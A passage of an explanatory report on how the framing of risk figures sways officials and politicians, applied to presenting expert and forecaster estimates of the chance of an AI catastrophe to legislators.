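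Toma and Bell suggest that people facing a hard judgement start from a default idea of what a programme is worth and adjust it only partway towards the evidence. Suppose an official's default is 10,000 person-years, and the official gives the default and the evidence equal weight. The official would then value a programme that delivers 2,000 person-years at 6,000 and one that delivers 50,000 at 30,000, overvaluing the weak programme and undervaluing the strong one. The aids worked mainly by lowering officials' valuations of the weaker programmes, which fits the suggestion that officials overvalue them.

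Officials might also have taken the calculator as a hint to focus on cost per person. But the main results held up in a version with members of the public, who earned money by predicting the most common answer. Officials who had used one of the aids did no better on later programmes without it, so a briefer would have to supply the comparison every time.

These results don't come from comparing relative risk reductions with absolute ones, but they are relevant once a briefer has followed the usual advice and supplied absolute figures. An official who reads that one safeguard cuts annual risk by 0.8 percentage points and another by 0.09 may value the first more highly, but by much less than the ninefold difference justifies. The results most directly support presenting both safeguards on the same page, in the same unit and with their costs.

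### Gains, losses and elections

Even absolute figures can be framed in more than one way. In the best-known demonstration, devised by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a disease is expected to kill 600 people. Some participants choose between a programme that will save 200 people and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Others choose between a programme under which 400 people will die and one with a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 do. The two pairs of options are identical, and every option leads to 400 deaths on average. Typically, most people who read about lives saved prefer the certain option, and most people who read about deaths prefer the gamble.

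Sheffer and Loewen (2019), in *Accountability, Framing Effects, and Risk-Seeking by Elected Representatives*, gave a modified version of this problem to 440 serving local politicians across the United States. The politicians' willingness to take risks also depended on whether the outcomes were described as gains or losses, so holding office evidently doesn't stop wording from affecting people's attitude to risk.

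Sheffer and Loewen also prompted some of the politicians to think about their accountability to voters. This made them more inclined to choose the risky option, but only if they were interested in running again. The finding makes it harder to predict politicians' reactions from experiments with civil servants, who don't face re-election. It also means the same figures could lead two members of one committee to different choices because one of them is about to retire.

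In one experiment, researchers emailed 17,400 Italian local politicians, and 1,406 answered. The politicians read a fictional report on school meals, followed by a proposal to improve the service. In the report, some read that 90% of meals met national quality standards, others read that 10% did not, and a third group read both figures. Everyone then chose how much to change the fees that pay for the meals, from a 5% cut to a 10% rise.

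| What the report stated | Average change in fees that politicians preferred |
|---|---|
| 90% of meals meet the standards | +3.6% |
| 10% of meals do not | +4.5% |
| Both figures | +3.8% |

The first two groups differ by about a quarter of a standard deviation, less than the effect of relative figures on persuasion in the medical trials. Politicians who saw both figures answered much like those who saw only the favourable one, so most of the difference came from showing the failure rate by itself. A briefer on AI safeguards could present both figures by writing that a filter "blocks 90% of dangerous requests and lets 10% through".

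The researchers also added arguments to the proposal. A sentence about healthier and more ethically produced food raised the fees politicians would accept, though by less than the negative figure did. Sentences about efficiency or parents' fears made no difference. When pie charts replaced the text, politicians preferred smaller fee increases, perhaps because a chart makes it obvious that nearly all the meals already pass. The charts also seemed to weaken the effect of the framing, although the evidence was less clear.

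### Statistics and personal stories

Politicians rarely receive a number without also hearing stories from constituents, colleagues and campaigners, and those stories can lead them to disregard the number. Cruz (2025), in *The Influence of Episodic Information on Political Elites*, tested this in survey experiments with 300 elected officials in Chile. When the officials assessed a public service, they relied on accounts of individual experience and largely ignored the statistics. They also remembered the personal accounts better. The effects were about the same size among 1,325 Chilean citizens.

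Cruz cites research on memory in which a statistic's effect on people's beliefs shrank by 73% within a day, while a story's shrank by 32%. If legislators forget at a similar rate, a statistic from a morning briefing will have lost most of its influence by the next day's vote, whatever its format. Briefers also cannot rely on asking legislators what they prefer. In earlier work with citizens, people responded more to stories even when they said they preferred statistics.

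Not every experiment has found that anecdotes have this effect. Cruz suggests that the anecdotes in some earlier studies were too dull to provoke an emotional response, which is plausible, but the same explanation could be given for any null result. Numbers and anecdotes about AI risk often appear together. The CBS headline, for instance, included both a probability and an insider's warning, and a reader might remember the insider and forget the number.

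### Ratio bias

Expected frequencies such as "3 in 1,000" help people with calculations, but they introduce ratio bias, the tendency to pay too much attention to the numerator (3) and too little to the denominator (1,000). The experiments described here tested for this bias only in ordinary citizens, not in officials or politicians.

*Ratio Bias and Policy Preferences* (Pedersen, 2016) illustrates ratio bias with two urns of jellybeans. One holds 10 beans, of which 1 is red, and the other holds 100, of which 10 are red. Anyone who draws a red bean without looking wins a prize. The chances are equal, but most people prefer the larger urn, and many still prefer it when it holds only 7 red beans and the odds are worse. In another experiment Pedersen describes, people rated cancer as riskier when they read that it kills 1,286 out of 10,000 people than when they read 24.14 out of 100, although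 the second rate is nearly twice as high.

The denominator can also be a period of time. People rate a cause of death as riskier when they see deaths per year than when they see the equivalent number per day. A tax rise of $420 a year likewise sounds larger than one of $35 a month.

Pedersen tested whether the way a number is presented affects political opinions in a survey of 1,007 Danes. They chose between leaving things as they were and a policy that would help more young people complete an education but would raise taxes. Some read that 8 out of every 100 young people failed to complete an education, and others that 5,600 out of 70,000 did, which is the same share. The tax rise was described as either 250 kroner a month or 3,000 kroner a year. These changes of wording considerably raised or lowered support for the policy. The effect appeared in most groups, largely regardless of numerical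 ability or political leaning, although Pedersen had expected people who were good with numbers to resist it.

Results for official statistics are more mixed. In 2018, researchers showed 841 American adults the national figures for violent crime in one of six forms and asked them to rate the risk from 0 to 10. People who read "400 per 100,000 inhabitants", the form that the FBI normally uses, gave an average rating of 5.1. When the rate was given per 1,000, 10,000 or million inhabitants, the differences from that rating were not statistically significant. The average was 4.3 for ".004 per inhabitant" and 5.7 for the total of 1,223,265 offences, though the difference between 5.7 and 5.1 fell just short of statistical significance. Results for infant mortality were less regular, but again the total caused the most alarm and the rate per birth the least.

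A total like that is an absolute number but not an absolute risk, because it omits how many people could have been affected. In an AI briefing, "a million people without electricity" is the size of a harm and "2% a year" is its probability. A reader who sees only the first figure gets the kind of number that was most alarming in the crime experiment, without the probability of the harm.

Ratio bias is a good reason to keep the denominator the same throughout a comparison. A legislator who reads that one system carries a risk of 3 in 1,000 and another a risk of 20 in 10,000 may think the second is riskier, although its risk is a third lower. Time periods should also match. A constant risk of 0.5% a year comes to about 5% over ten years, so a briefer who gives one risk per year and another per decade makes the second look larger.

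### From these experiments to AI risk

The officials and politicians in these experiments saw no figures about AI. Applying the results to catastrophic AI risk therefore means assuming that people treat figures about that risk roughly as they treat figures about health programmes, school meals and crime.

The assumption looks fairly safe with regard to who took part in the studies. Politicians and citizens reacted alike in Chile, as did doctors and patients in the Geneva survey. Cruz also cites an analysis of many experiments that suggests researchers have overestimated the gap between political elites and the public. The federal employees were somewhat more responsive to impact than the public, but the confidence interval around their result extends down to the public's 0.21. Ratio bias affected numerate and less numerate Danes alike, so it probably affects legislators too.

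These respondents, however, are unlikely to be typical of their colleagues. Only 13% of the 1,469 federal employees whom the Office of Evaluation Sciences contacted took part, and only 8% of the Italian politicians did. Many of the federal employees came through their agencies' evaluation offices and knew they had been chosen for that reason. The World Bank article notes that this may have encouraged them to pay more attention to the evidence, in which case ordinary officials could be even less responsive. Better samples are possible. *Distributional dilemmas in health policy* surveyed the 135 most senior officials in Ontario's health ministry, and 80 of the 131 who were still eligible gave usable answers. However, that survey asked how to divide benefits between patients, not how to present them.

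All the choices were hypothetical, and participants made them quickly. The median federal employee finished the survey in 23 minutes. A real decision about an AI law takes months and involves lobbyists, party leaders and journalists, any of whom may influence it more than the format of a number does. Their involvement could erase a small framing effect, or preserve it if people keep repeating the first version of a figure they hear.

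The stakes differ even more, because no one in these experiments had to weigh a small chance of an enormous harm. In the original disease problem the gamble succeeds one time in three, and people may treat a chance of one in a thousand quite differently. Toma and Bell varied how many people a programme helped and for how long, but not the probability of a disaster without it. If their elasticity of 0.24 for the number of people held at any scale, officials would pay only about 28 times as much to protect a billion people as to protect a thousand. That calculation goes far beyond what the experiment tested, and some officials may see a threat to humanity as a different kind of problem, to which no price per person applies. Still, nothing in the results suggests that officials' concern automatically grows in proportion to the size of a harm.

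The survey of health authorities comes closest to AI risk in one respect, because the gap between formats was largest where the outcome was rarest. But its results came from medical research, and members could take the baseline as given, whereas for many AI risks someone has to estimate the baseline.

Finally, participants answered alone, whereas legislators work with staff and in committees, which could help. A staff member may notice a missing baseline, and a committee that considers several proposals together gets something like the side-by-side comparison that made federal employees more responsive. The Office of Evaluation Sciences suggests arranging such comparisons by making funding decisions together on one day. But staff also shorten what they pass on. If an adviser reduces "from 0.5% to 2% a year" to "four times as likely", the legislator receives only the relative figure, even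 if the original briefing was careful.

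## Stating the chance of an AI catastrophe

A percentage for the chance of an AI catastrophe means little without the words around it, so shortening the statement can easily distort it. On 9 September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems act in line with human goals, wrote on X that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade."

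Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, reprinted the post, and the coverage shows how quickly such a figure changes. The CBS News headline left out the decade. Maxwell's headline kept it but changed "more than 10%" to 10%. The article's first sentence replaced the decade with "in the future" and added a condition that is not in the post, "without proper safeguards". The post is also slightly ambiguous, since "it" could be the chance that AI kills everyone or the chance that AI becomes able to, and journalists read it the first way.

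A complete statement of the chance of an AI catastrophe includes the event, the period, any conditions and who made the estimate. The writer also chooses a number format, which can matter more than all the other choices when the chance is very small.

### Which event

People use "catastrophe" for anything from 50 deaths to human extinction. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists estimates from well-known people in AI that sound comparable but concern different events. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize winner whose work helped found modern AI, gave a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes human extinction. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include outcomes much milder than extinction.

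Surveys define their events more carefully, but their definitions differ. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". That includes a future in which people survive but no longer control what happens to them. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left.

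The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are generalists chosen for their strong records in forecasting tournaments. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey round from May and June 2026 that covered both a very large catastrophe and a much smaller one. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise their answers.

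| Whose estimate | Event | Period and conditions | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans | Next decade | Over 10% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | No period | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Tournament's AI experts, 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | By 2100 | Median 3% |
| Tournament's superforecasters, 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | By 2100 | Median 0.38% |
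| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of people within five years | By 2100, if AI progress is slow | Median 2% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of people within five years | By 2100, if AI progress is rapid | Median 10% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | An AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage | By 2050 | Median 62% |
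| Delphi experts, 2025 | Dangerous AI capabilities cause over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or similarly grave harm to society | Five years, with no new safeguards | Mean 21.5% |

One panel of experts supplied both the 2% and the 62%. Each is a fair answer to a different question, but a briefing that called both events "an AI catastrophe" would not help policymakers. A monetary threshold also covers events that few people would picture when they hear "catastrophe". A loss of $100 billion would meet the Delphi definition even if nobody died, and the FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cybercrime in 2025. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds for different kinds of harm may not be equivalent.

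The choice of event can even reverse the ranking of two risks. The tournament's superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of killing a tenth of humanity within some five-year period before 2100, and AI a 2.1% chance. For extinction, they gave AI a 0.38% chance and nuclear war 0.074%. Someone who wanted to direct attention to either danger could cite a true figure that ranks it higher.

Loss of control is the hardest of these events to state because it isn't defined by a number of deaths. Axios quotes Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had just joined OpenAI's board. He expects humanity to lose control of superintelligence permanently if developers build it without better alignment, and says that in that case most people "could die". Writing that "Christiano expects most people to die" would misreport him, because it leaves out the condition and presents a possibility as an expectation.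 A briefer who uses "loss of control" should describe it concretely, for example as AI systems that no government or company can switch off.

### Over what period

"More than 10% within the next decade" and "more than 1% a year" can describe the same risk, but the first probably sounds worse, just as a death rate sounds worse when given per year than per day.

Converting between periods takes one formula. If the risk is p in each year, the chance of getting through one year safely is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through n years in a row is (1 − p)^n. Therefore:

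risk over n years = 1 − (1 − p)^n

To go the other way, from a risk P over n years to an annual risk:

annual risk = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

A 10% risk over a decade equals an annual risk of 1 − 0.9^(1/10), or about 1.05%. An annual risk of 1.5% equals a ten-year risk of 1 − 0.985^10, or about 14%. Multiplying 1.5% by ten gives 15%, which is close enough for most purposes, but the shortcut fails over long periods. Over 75 years, it gives an impossible 112.5%.

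The 1.5% comes from a Forecasting Research Institute survey of experts, most with doctorates, about the risk of a human-caused epidemic. Their median estimate was 0.3% a year at baseline, rising to 1.5% for 2028 if AI language models reached certain capabilities by early 2026. The table extends both figures, and Hubinger's 10%, to other periods.

| Annual risk | Over 10 years | Over 25 years | Over 75 years |
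|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 3.0% | 7.2% | 20% |
| 1.05% | 10% | 23% | 55% |
| 1.5% | 14% | 31% | 68% |

The relative risk also changes with the period. An annual risk of 1.5% is five times an annual risk of 0.3%, but over 75 years the ratio falls to about 3.4, because the larger risk has less room to grow before it reaches 100%. Both "1.5%" and "five times the baseline" are therefore incomplete without a stated period.

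All these conversions assume that the risk is the same every year, which is doubtful for AI. Hubinger considers the risk from current models low, so most of his 10% must fall later in the decade, and "about 1% this year" would misstate his view. The tournament's superforecasters expected an even steeper rise. Their medians for extinction from AI were 0.0001% by 2030, 0.03% by 2050 and 0.38% by 2100. Spreading the 2100 figure evenly over the years from 2022 would give about 0.04% by 2030, nearly 400 times their median.

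The formula can also overstate the long-run risk when the annual figure is an average over very different possibilities. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that AI carries a risk of 15% a year, and a nine-in-ten chance that it carries none. This year's risk is then 1.5%. The risk over ten years is one tenth of 1 − 0.85^10, or 8%, but the formula gives 14% because it holds the annual risk at 1.5%, even though each safe year would be some evidence that AI is harmless.

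Assuming a constant annual risk may be reasonable for smaller harms. LEAP's experts gave a 62% chance of an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, or about 4% a year at a constant rate. At that rate, roughly half of the 62% would fall before the end of 2035. When asked separately when such an event would happen if it happened at all, the experts gave even odds that it would be by 2035.

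It is safest to quote an estimate for the period its author used. If policymakers need a figure for another period, the briefer can add one, label it as a conversion and say that it assumes the risk is constant over time.

### Under what conditions

Many estimates are conditional on something else happening first. LEAP asked for the chance that AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of people within five years, under two scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. AI is a capable assistant to human workers in the slow scenario, and can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks in the rapid one.

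| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Relative risk | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 | 0.92 percentage points |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 | 4 percentage points |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 | 8 percentage points |

The Forecasting Research Institute summarises these medians as "roughly 5x", which is right for 2050 and 2100. For 2030 the ratio is 12.5, the largest in the table, although the difference in percentage points is the smallest. A briefer who wanted to alarm people could accurately cite the ratio of 12.5 for the near term and the difference of 8 percentage points for the long term.

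The overall chance of a catastrophe, which neither column gives, depends on how likely each scenario is. If rapid progress had a 30% chance and slow progress 70%, the overall risk by 2100 would be 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2% = 4.4%. A headline that reported "10%" without mentioning that it assumes rapid progress would overstate the overall risk by more than a factor of two.

Estimates also depend on which safeguards are assumed. In the Delphi study, experts judged that 18 of 24 types of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years under business as usual, meaning that governments and companies keep their existing practices but add no safeguards specific to AI. With the study's "pragmatic mitigations", the number of risks above 10% fell to five, though all 24 stayed above 5%. The 24 percentages can't be added because the categories overlap. Saeri and colleagues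 note that an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs in two of them.

The phrase "without proper safeguards" in Maxwell's article changes the meaning of the 10% figure. If 10% were the risk without safeguards, a legislator could reasonably expect new laws to reduce it. But Hubinger's post gives an overall estimate, which presumably already allows for the safeguards he expects companies and governments to adopt.

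### Whose estimate

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, 169 people forecast risks from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other sources. Some were experts in those subjects and others were superforecasters. They gave estimates privately, then argued in teams and revised their answers. There were prizes for persuasive explanations.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. The gap between the two groups was widest for AI, measured in percentage points. The AI experts' final median for extinction from AI was 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%.

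Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, points out in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that whether the months of debate brought the groups closer depends on the measure. The AI experts had started at 6% and the superforecasters at 0.5%. The gap between them shrank by more than half, from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the ratio fell only from 12 to about 8. Karger puts little weight on the convergence. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed account, concludes that neither side materially moved the other.

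Neither group is clearly the right one to quote. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions about the next year or two. The experts may already have been unusually worried, since about 42% of them, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a threat to humanity's survival. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 forecasts that had come due by mid-2025 and found that the two groups had done about equally well. Some critics doubt that policy should use anyone's estimates of the chance of catastrophe.

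Who is asked can matter even more than expertise. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports how the audience at a public Harvard event on AI and extinction answered a question adapted from the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Before the event, the audience's median answer was in the 40% to 60% band, compared with 5% among the researchers. Several things could explain the gap, because the audience had chosen to attend, two years of AI progress had passed since the survey, and the organisers had added the word "unimpeded" to the question.

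The figure also depends on which average is used. The researchers' median was 5%, but their mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave very high answers, which raise the mean but not the median. "The average AI researcher" could refer to either. LEAP reports medians and the Delphi study reports means, which is one more reason not to compare their figures directly.

People who seem to disagree completely may disagree mainly about timing. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people with opposing views. The concerned group gave a 25% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and the sceptics 0.1%, a 250-fold difference. When asked about the next 1,000 years and a wider set of bad outcomes, including AI halving the human population, the concerned group gave 40% and the sceptics 30%. A legislator who heard only the sceptics' 0.1% figure would not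 guess that they saw a serious danger further off.

A full statement of one LEAP result might read: "In one mid-2026 survey, the median AI expert gave a 5% chance that AI would directly cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2050 if AI progress up to 2030 is rapid, and a 1% chance if it is slow." This sentence is long for a briefing, but most cuts would change its meaning.

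### Percentages, odds and fixed denominators

The tournament's organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates from the general public. Their median estimates of the chance of human extinction by 2100 were 5% from any cause and 2% from AI. Both figures were between the superforecasters' and the experts' estimates.

The organisers then asked the same group again with a different method. They showed people ten events with known probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), and asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median estimate for extinction from any cause fell by a factor of 750,000, from 5% to 1 in 15 million. The median for extinction from AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

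The examples and the answer format changed at the same time, so the result can't show how much each contributed. The examples may have lowered people's answers, since several of them were tiny. The format may have lowered them too, because people usually see percentages used for fairly likely events, such as election results, and "1 in X" used for lotteries. These people were also answering for the second time, and some may have taken the new question as a hint that their first answer was too high.

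A follow-up suggests that the examples affected respondents' answers. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that when the researchers removed the smallest probabilities from the list, several respondents chose the smallest one left. Those respondents may have meant that the event was extremely unlikely, without having a particular number in mind.

The experiment gives no reason to treat either 1 in 15 million or 5% as the public's true belief. At a constant rate, a risk of 1 in 15 million by 2100 would mean that humanity could expect to last more than a billion years, but when people in the public survey had to name the year in which humans would die out, the median answer was 2500. The 5% fits that date better. As of 2024 the organisers had not tried the second method on superforecasters or experts, so nobody knew how much it would have changed their estimates of 0.38% and 3%.

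Describing the chance of an AI catastrophe in words is no safer than giving a number. Karger recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, was asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction. Khan said she was optimistic, then put the probability at "maybe like 15%". A briefer who reported her answer as "a low risk", or converted her optimism into a low number, would mislead people.

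The evidence on how to present a small chance, as opposed to how to elicit one, is indirect. Benda and colleagues found in favour of rates such as "12 in 100", but their finding concerns chances thousands of times larger than some in AI forecasts. The superforecasters' medians for extinction from AI show what a reader has to do to understand each format.

| By | Percentage | "1 in X" | Per million |
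|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1 in 3,300 | 300 |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 1 in 260 | 3,800 |

Percentages make the reader count zeros. With "1 in X", a larger number means a smaller risk, and the reader has to divide to compare two rows. The fixed denominator makes the growth easy to see and lets the reader subtract one row from another. However, "3,800 in a million" may seem larger than "0.38%", an effect called ratio bias. Printing the percentage beside the count can help readers notice that the two are equal.

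Expected frequencies can also mislead when the event can happen only once. "Out of 1,000 patients, 30 will have a heart attack" describes people a doctor could count. But there is only one Earth, and a reader who sees "a 30 in 1,000 chance of extinction" might think that 30 people in every 1,000 would die. "In 30 of 1,000 possible futures, nobody survives" is clumsier but makes clear what the 1,000 refers to.

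### Comparisons with familiar risks

A comparison can make a small number meaningful, but the public survey suggests that it can also change people's judgement a lot. The choice of examples can therefore affect how readers judge the risk. A list that runs from a coin toss to a lightning strike at least includes probabilities above and below the AI figure.

The superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100 is about 1,100 times the lifetime chance of dying from lightning. The comparison works fairly well for one person's risk, because the periods are similar and extinction would kill the reader along with everyone else. But it leaves out that lightning kills people one at a time and that a society recovers from those deaths.

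Comparisons to plane crashes are more likely to mislead. Axios asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. This shows that almost nobody would accept such odds from another industry. But a passenger may picture a one-in-ten chance of dying on that flight, while Hubinger's estimate covers a decade. Spread evenly, 10% over ten years is about 1 in 830,000 per hour, so a plane with the same hourly risk would crash on about one in 83,000 ten-hour flights.

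Converted to an hourly rate, the estimate is still about 1,200 times the US aviation limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. That remains alarming, and a regulator can check the comparison. But it compares the loss of one plane with the loss of everyone, and it compares a limit that engineers test against flight records with one researcher's judgement.

The tournament's superforecasters thought extinction from AI roughly a hundred times as likely as extinction from natural causes, which include asteroids and volcanoes. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids by counting craters and tracking objects in space, but there is no record of past AI catastrophes to use in the same way. Printing the two figures side by side can inform a discussion of priorities, but it may also make the AI figure look as well founded as the figure for natural causes.

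Comparing AI risk with the risk of pandemics and wars is more reliable when the same people estimate both, for the same event and period. LEAP asked experts for the chance that more than 10% of people die within five years, both from any cause and from AI. Assuming rapid AI progress, the experts' median estimates for such a catastrophe by 2100 were 15% from any cause and 10% from AI. Experts attributed a median of about two-thirds of the total risk to AI with rapid progress, and 30% with slow progress.

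The categories still overlap, since a pandemic that someone designed with an AI model could count as both a pandemic and an AI catastrophe. Some forecasters gave AI a high share of the risk because they thought it was becoming involved in every route to disaster, while others thought the dangers without AI were substantial on their own. "Two-thirds of the risk" is also a relative figure, so it should be reported with the 15%.

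## Showing disagreement and weak evidence behind an estimate

A briefing can name the event, period, conditions and forecaster without telling a legislator how much evidence supports the number. An estimate of 3% looks the same whether it comes from decades of accident records or from a hunch. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for calculating P(doom), an informal term for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.

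### The case against using the numbers

Some critics conclude that governments should disregard such numbers. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) object to using forecasts of extinction from AI in public policy, though not to researchers making them as an academic exercise. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and they find none in past cases, theory or forecasters' track records.

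An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. Extinction from AI has no good reference class. People have suggested the extinction of animal species and the industrial revolution, but neither helps much in estimating whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that nuclear escalation has no clear reference class either. Hickman, who worked for the forecasting platform Metaculus, thinks nuclear escalation is still worth forecasting, partly because forecasting makes people work out which events would raise the odds.

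A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Astronomers, for example, can use physics to extrapolate from small asteroid impacts to ones large enough to threaten humanity. Narayanan and Kapoor see no comparable theory of technological progress and government.

That leaves track records, which they consider useless for very rare events. They imagine two forecasters who answer different questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0% and 100%. One always gives the true probability. The other does the same, except when the true probability is below 1%, and then gives 1%. Under a common scoring rule, the first forecaster would need to make about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of scoring better than the second.

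The number is so large partly because only one question in a hundred concerns an event with a probability below 1%. A test made up entirely of rare events would expose a gross overestimate much sooner. If a forecaster correctly gives each of 300 unrelated events a 1% chance, there is only a 5% chance that none of them happens. But nobody can observe 300 opportunities for AI to cause extinction, so the test would have to use other events, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that skill at forecasting those would carry over to AI extinction. Their objection to track records therefore depends heavily on the lack of a reference class.

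Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that estimates of AI risk are too high, since people who think AI will change the world are more likely to work on it. They set aside reasons why forecasters might guess too low, because they think whoever wants to restrict AI has to justify the numbers. A commenter on their essay objected that the same uncertainty applies to their own claims. If nobody knows how large the risk is, it is hard to see how they can be confident that restricting AI development would probably increase it.

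The objection is good, but it doesn't refute their argument about the burden of proof. Forecasts can't settle who should bear that burden, and someone who puts it on AI developers can start from the same ignorance and reach the opposite conclusion. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* calls for urgent precautions if there is even a 1% chance that, within a decade, people develop technology that humanity might not survive.

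### Numbers and words

Narayanan and Kapoor add that policymakers interpret the same number very differently. Their example is Lina Khan's 15% estimate, which they consider about a thousand times too high for someone who claims to be an optimist, implying a cut-off for optimism near 0.015%. In their view, the numbers start as experts' vague fears and become vague fears again when policymakers read them, so everyone would do better to skip the numbers.

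The example also supports giving numbers, because the number revealed the disagreement. If Khan had said only "optimistic", listeners would have assumed their own figures.

*Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts how American intelligence analysts agreed in 1951 to call an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility" without agreeing on how likely it was. When one of them, Sherman Kent, asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 1 to 4 up to 4 to 1, or from 20% to 80%.

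Briefers who decline to give a number also leave policymakers to act on an unstated one. A legislator who rejects a costly safeguard because the danger is too speculative is acting as though the danger is small. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that are "compatible with a range of possible estimates of AI risk", and Hickman asks what range they mean.

The two sides are closer on what a briefing should contain. Narayanan and Kapoor want forecasters to explain their process and evidence, and they praise the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for doing so. They want policymakers to ignore surveys that only aggregate researchers' guesses. They also support forecasts of nearer, more measurable outcomes, such as AI's effects on jobs.

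### Which doubts apply to relative figures

A relative figure, such as "rapid progress makes catastrophe five times as likely", is still a guess if the two risks it compares are guesses, even though it doesn't commit anyone to an absolute risk.

The ratio of two risk estimates can be more reliable than either estimate. Suppose forecasters overstate every risk tenfold, so that true risks of 0.1% and 0.5% become 1% and 5%. The ratio is still five, although the difference has grown from 0.4 to 4 percentage points. But if forecasters never go below 1%, true risks of 0.01% and 0.05% both become 1%, and the fivefold difference disappears. Without a record of outcomes, nobody can tell which mistake the forecasters are making.

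Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is much weaker against ratios that researchers measure directly, such as how much more often testers succeed with an AI model than without it. Their doubts still apply when someone uses such a ratio to make a claim about real catastrophes.

A relative figure for a safeguard, such as "cuts the risk by half", also needs a realistic baseline, as another reader commented under the essay. For asteroids, it is clear what doing nothing means. But AI companies make their systems controllable partly because customers want products that do as they are told, so "the risk without safeguards" may describe a world that nobody expects.

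### Belief and Plausibility

A single probability also hides how much the forecaster doesn't know. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn (2026) suggests adding two quantities from evidence theory, a branch of mathematics.

Lohn explains them with a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides. One has a star and two are blank. The chance of rolling a star then has three reasonable answers:

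- Belief = the share of sides known to have a star = 1/6, or 17%.
- Probability = the share of the visible sides with a star = 1/3, or 33%. This assumes that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones.
- Plausibility = the share of sides that could have a star = 4/6, or 67%.

Belief and Plausibility differ because three sides of the die are hidden. If you could see them, all three answers would be the same number.

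To apply this to AI, an expert divides 100% among evidence that a catastrophe will happen, evidence that it won't, and ignorance. Belief is the share for a catastrophe, and Plausibility is that share plus ignorance. Lohn calculates the probability by dividing the share for a catastrophe by the sum of the shares for and against. In the invented example below, two advisers both give a 25% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050.

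| | Adviser A | Adviser B |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for a catastrophe | 25% | 5% |
| Evidence against | 75% | 15% |
| Ignorance | 0% | 80% |
| Belief | 25% | 5% |
| Probability | 25 ÷ (25 + 75) = 25% | 5 ÷ (5 + 15) = 25% |
| Plausibility | 100% − 75% = 25% | 100% − 15% = 85% |

Two advisers each put the probability of a catastrophe at 25%. Adviser A claims to know everything relevant, so by A's account new research would not change the estimate. Adviser B has seen very little, and assigns 5 points to evidence for a catastrophe, 15 to evidence against it, and the rest to ignorance. If a new study moved 10 points from ignorance to the evidence for a catastrophe, B's probability would double to 15 ÷ (15 + 15) = 50%. A policymaker who heard only "25%" from each adviser would not know that B's estimate could change so much.

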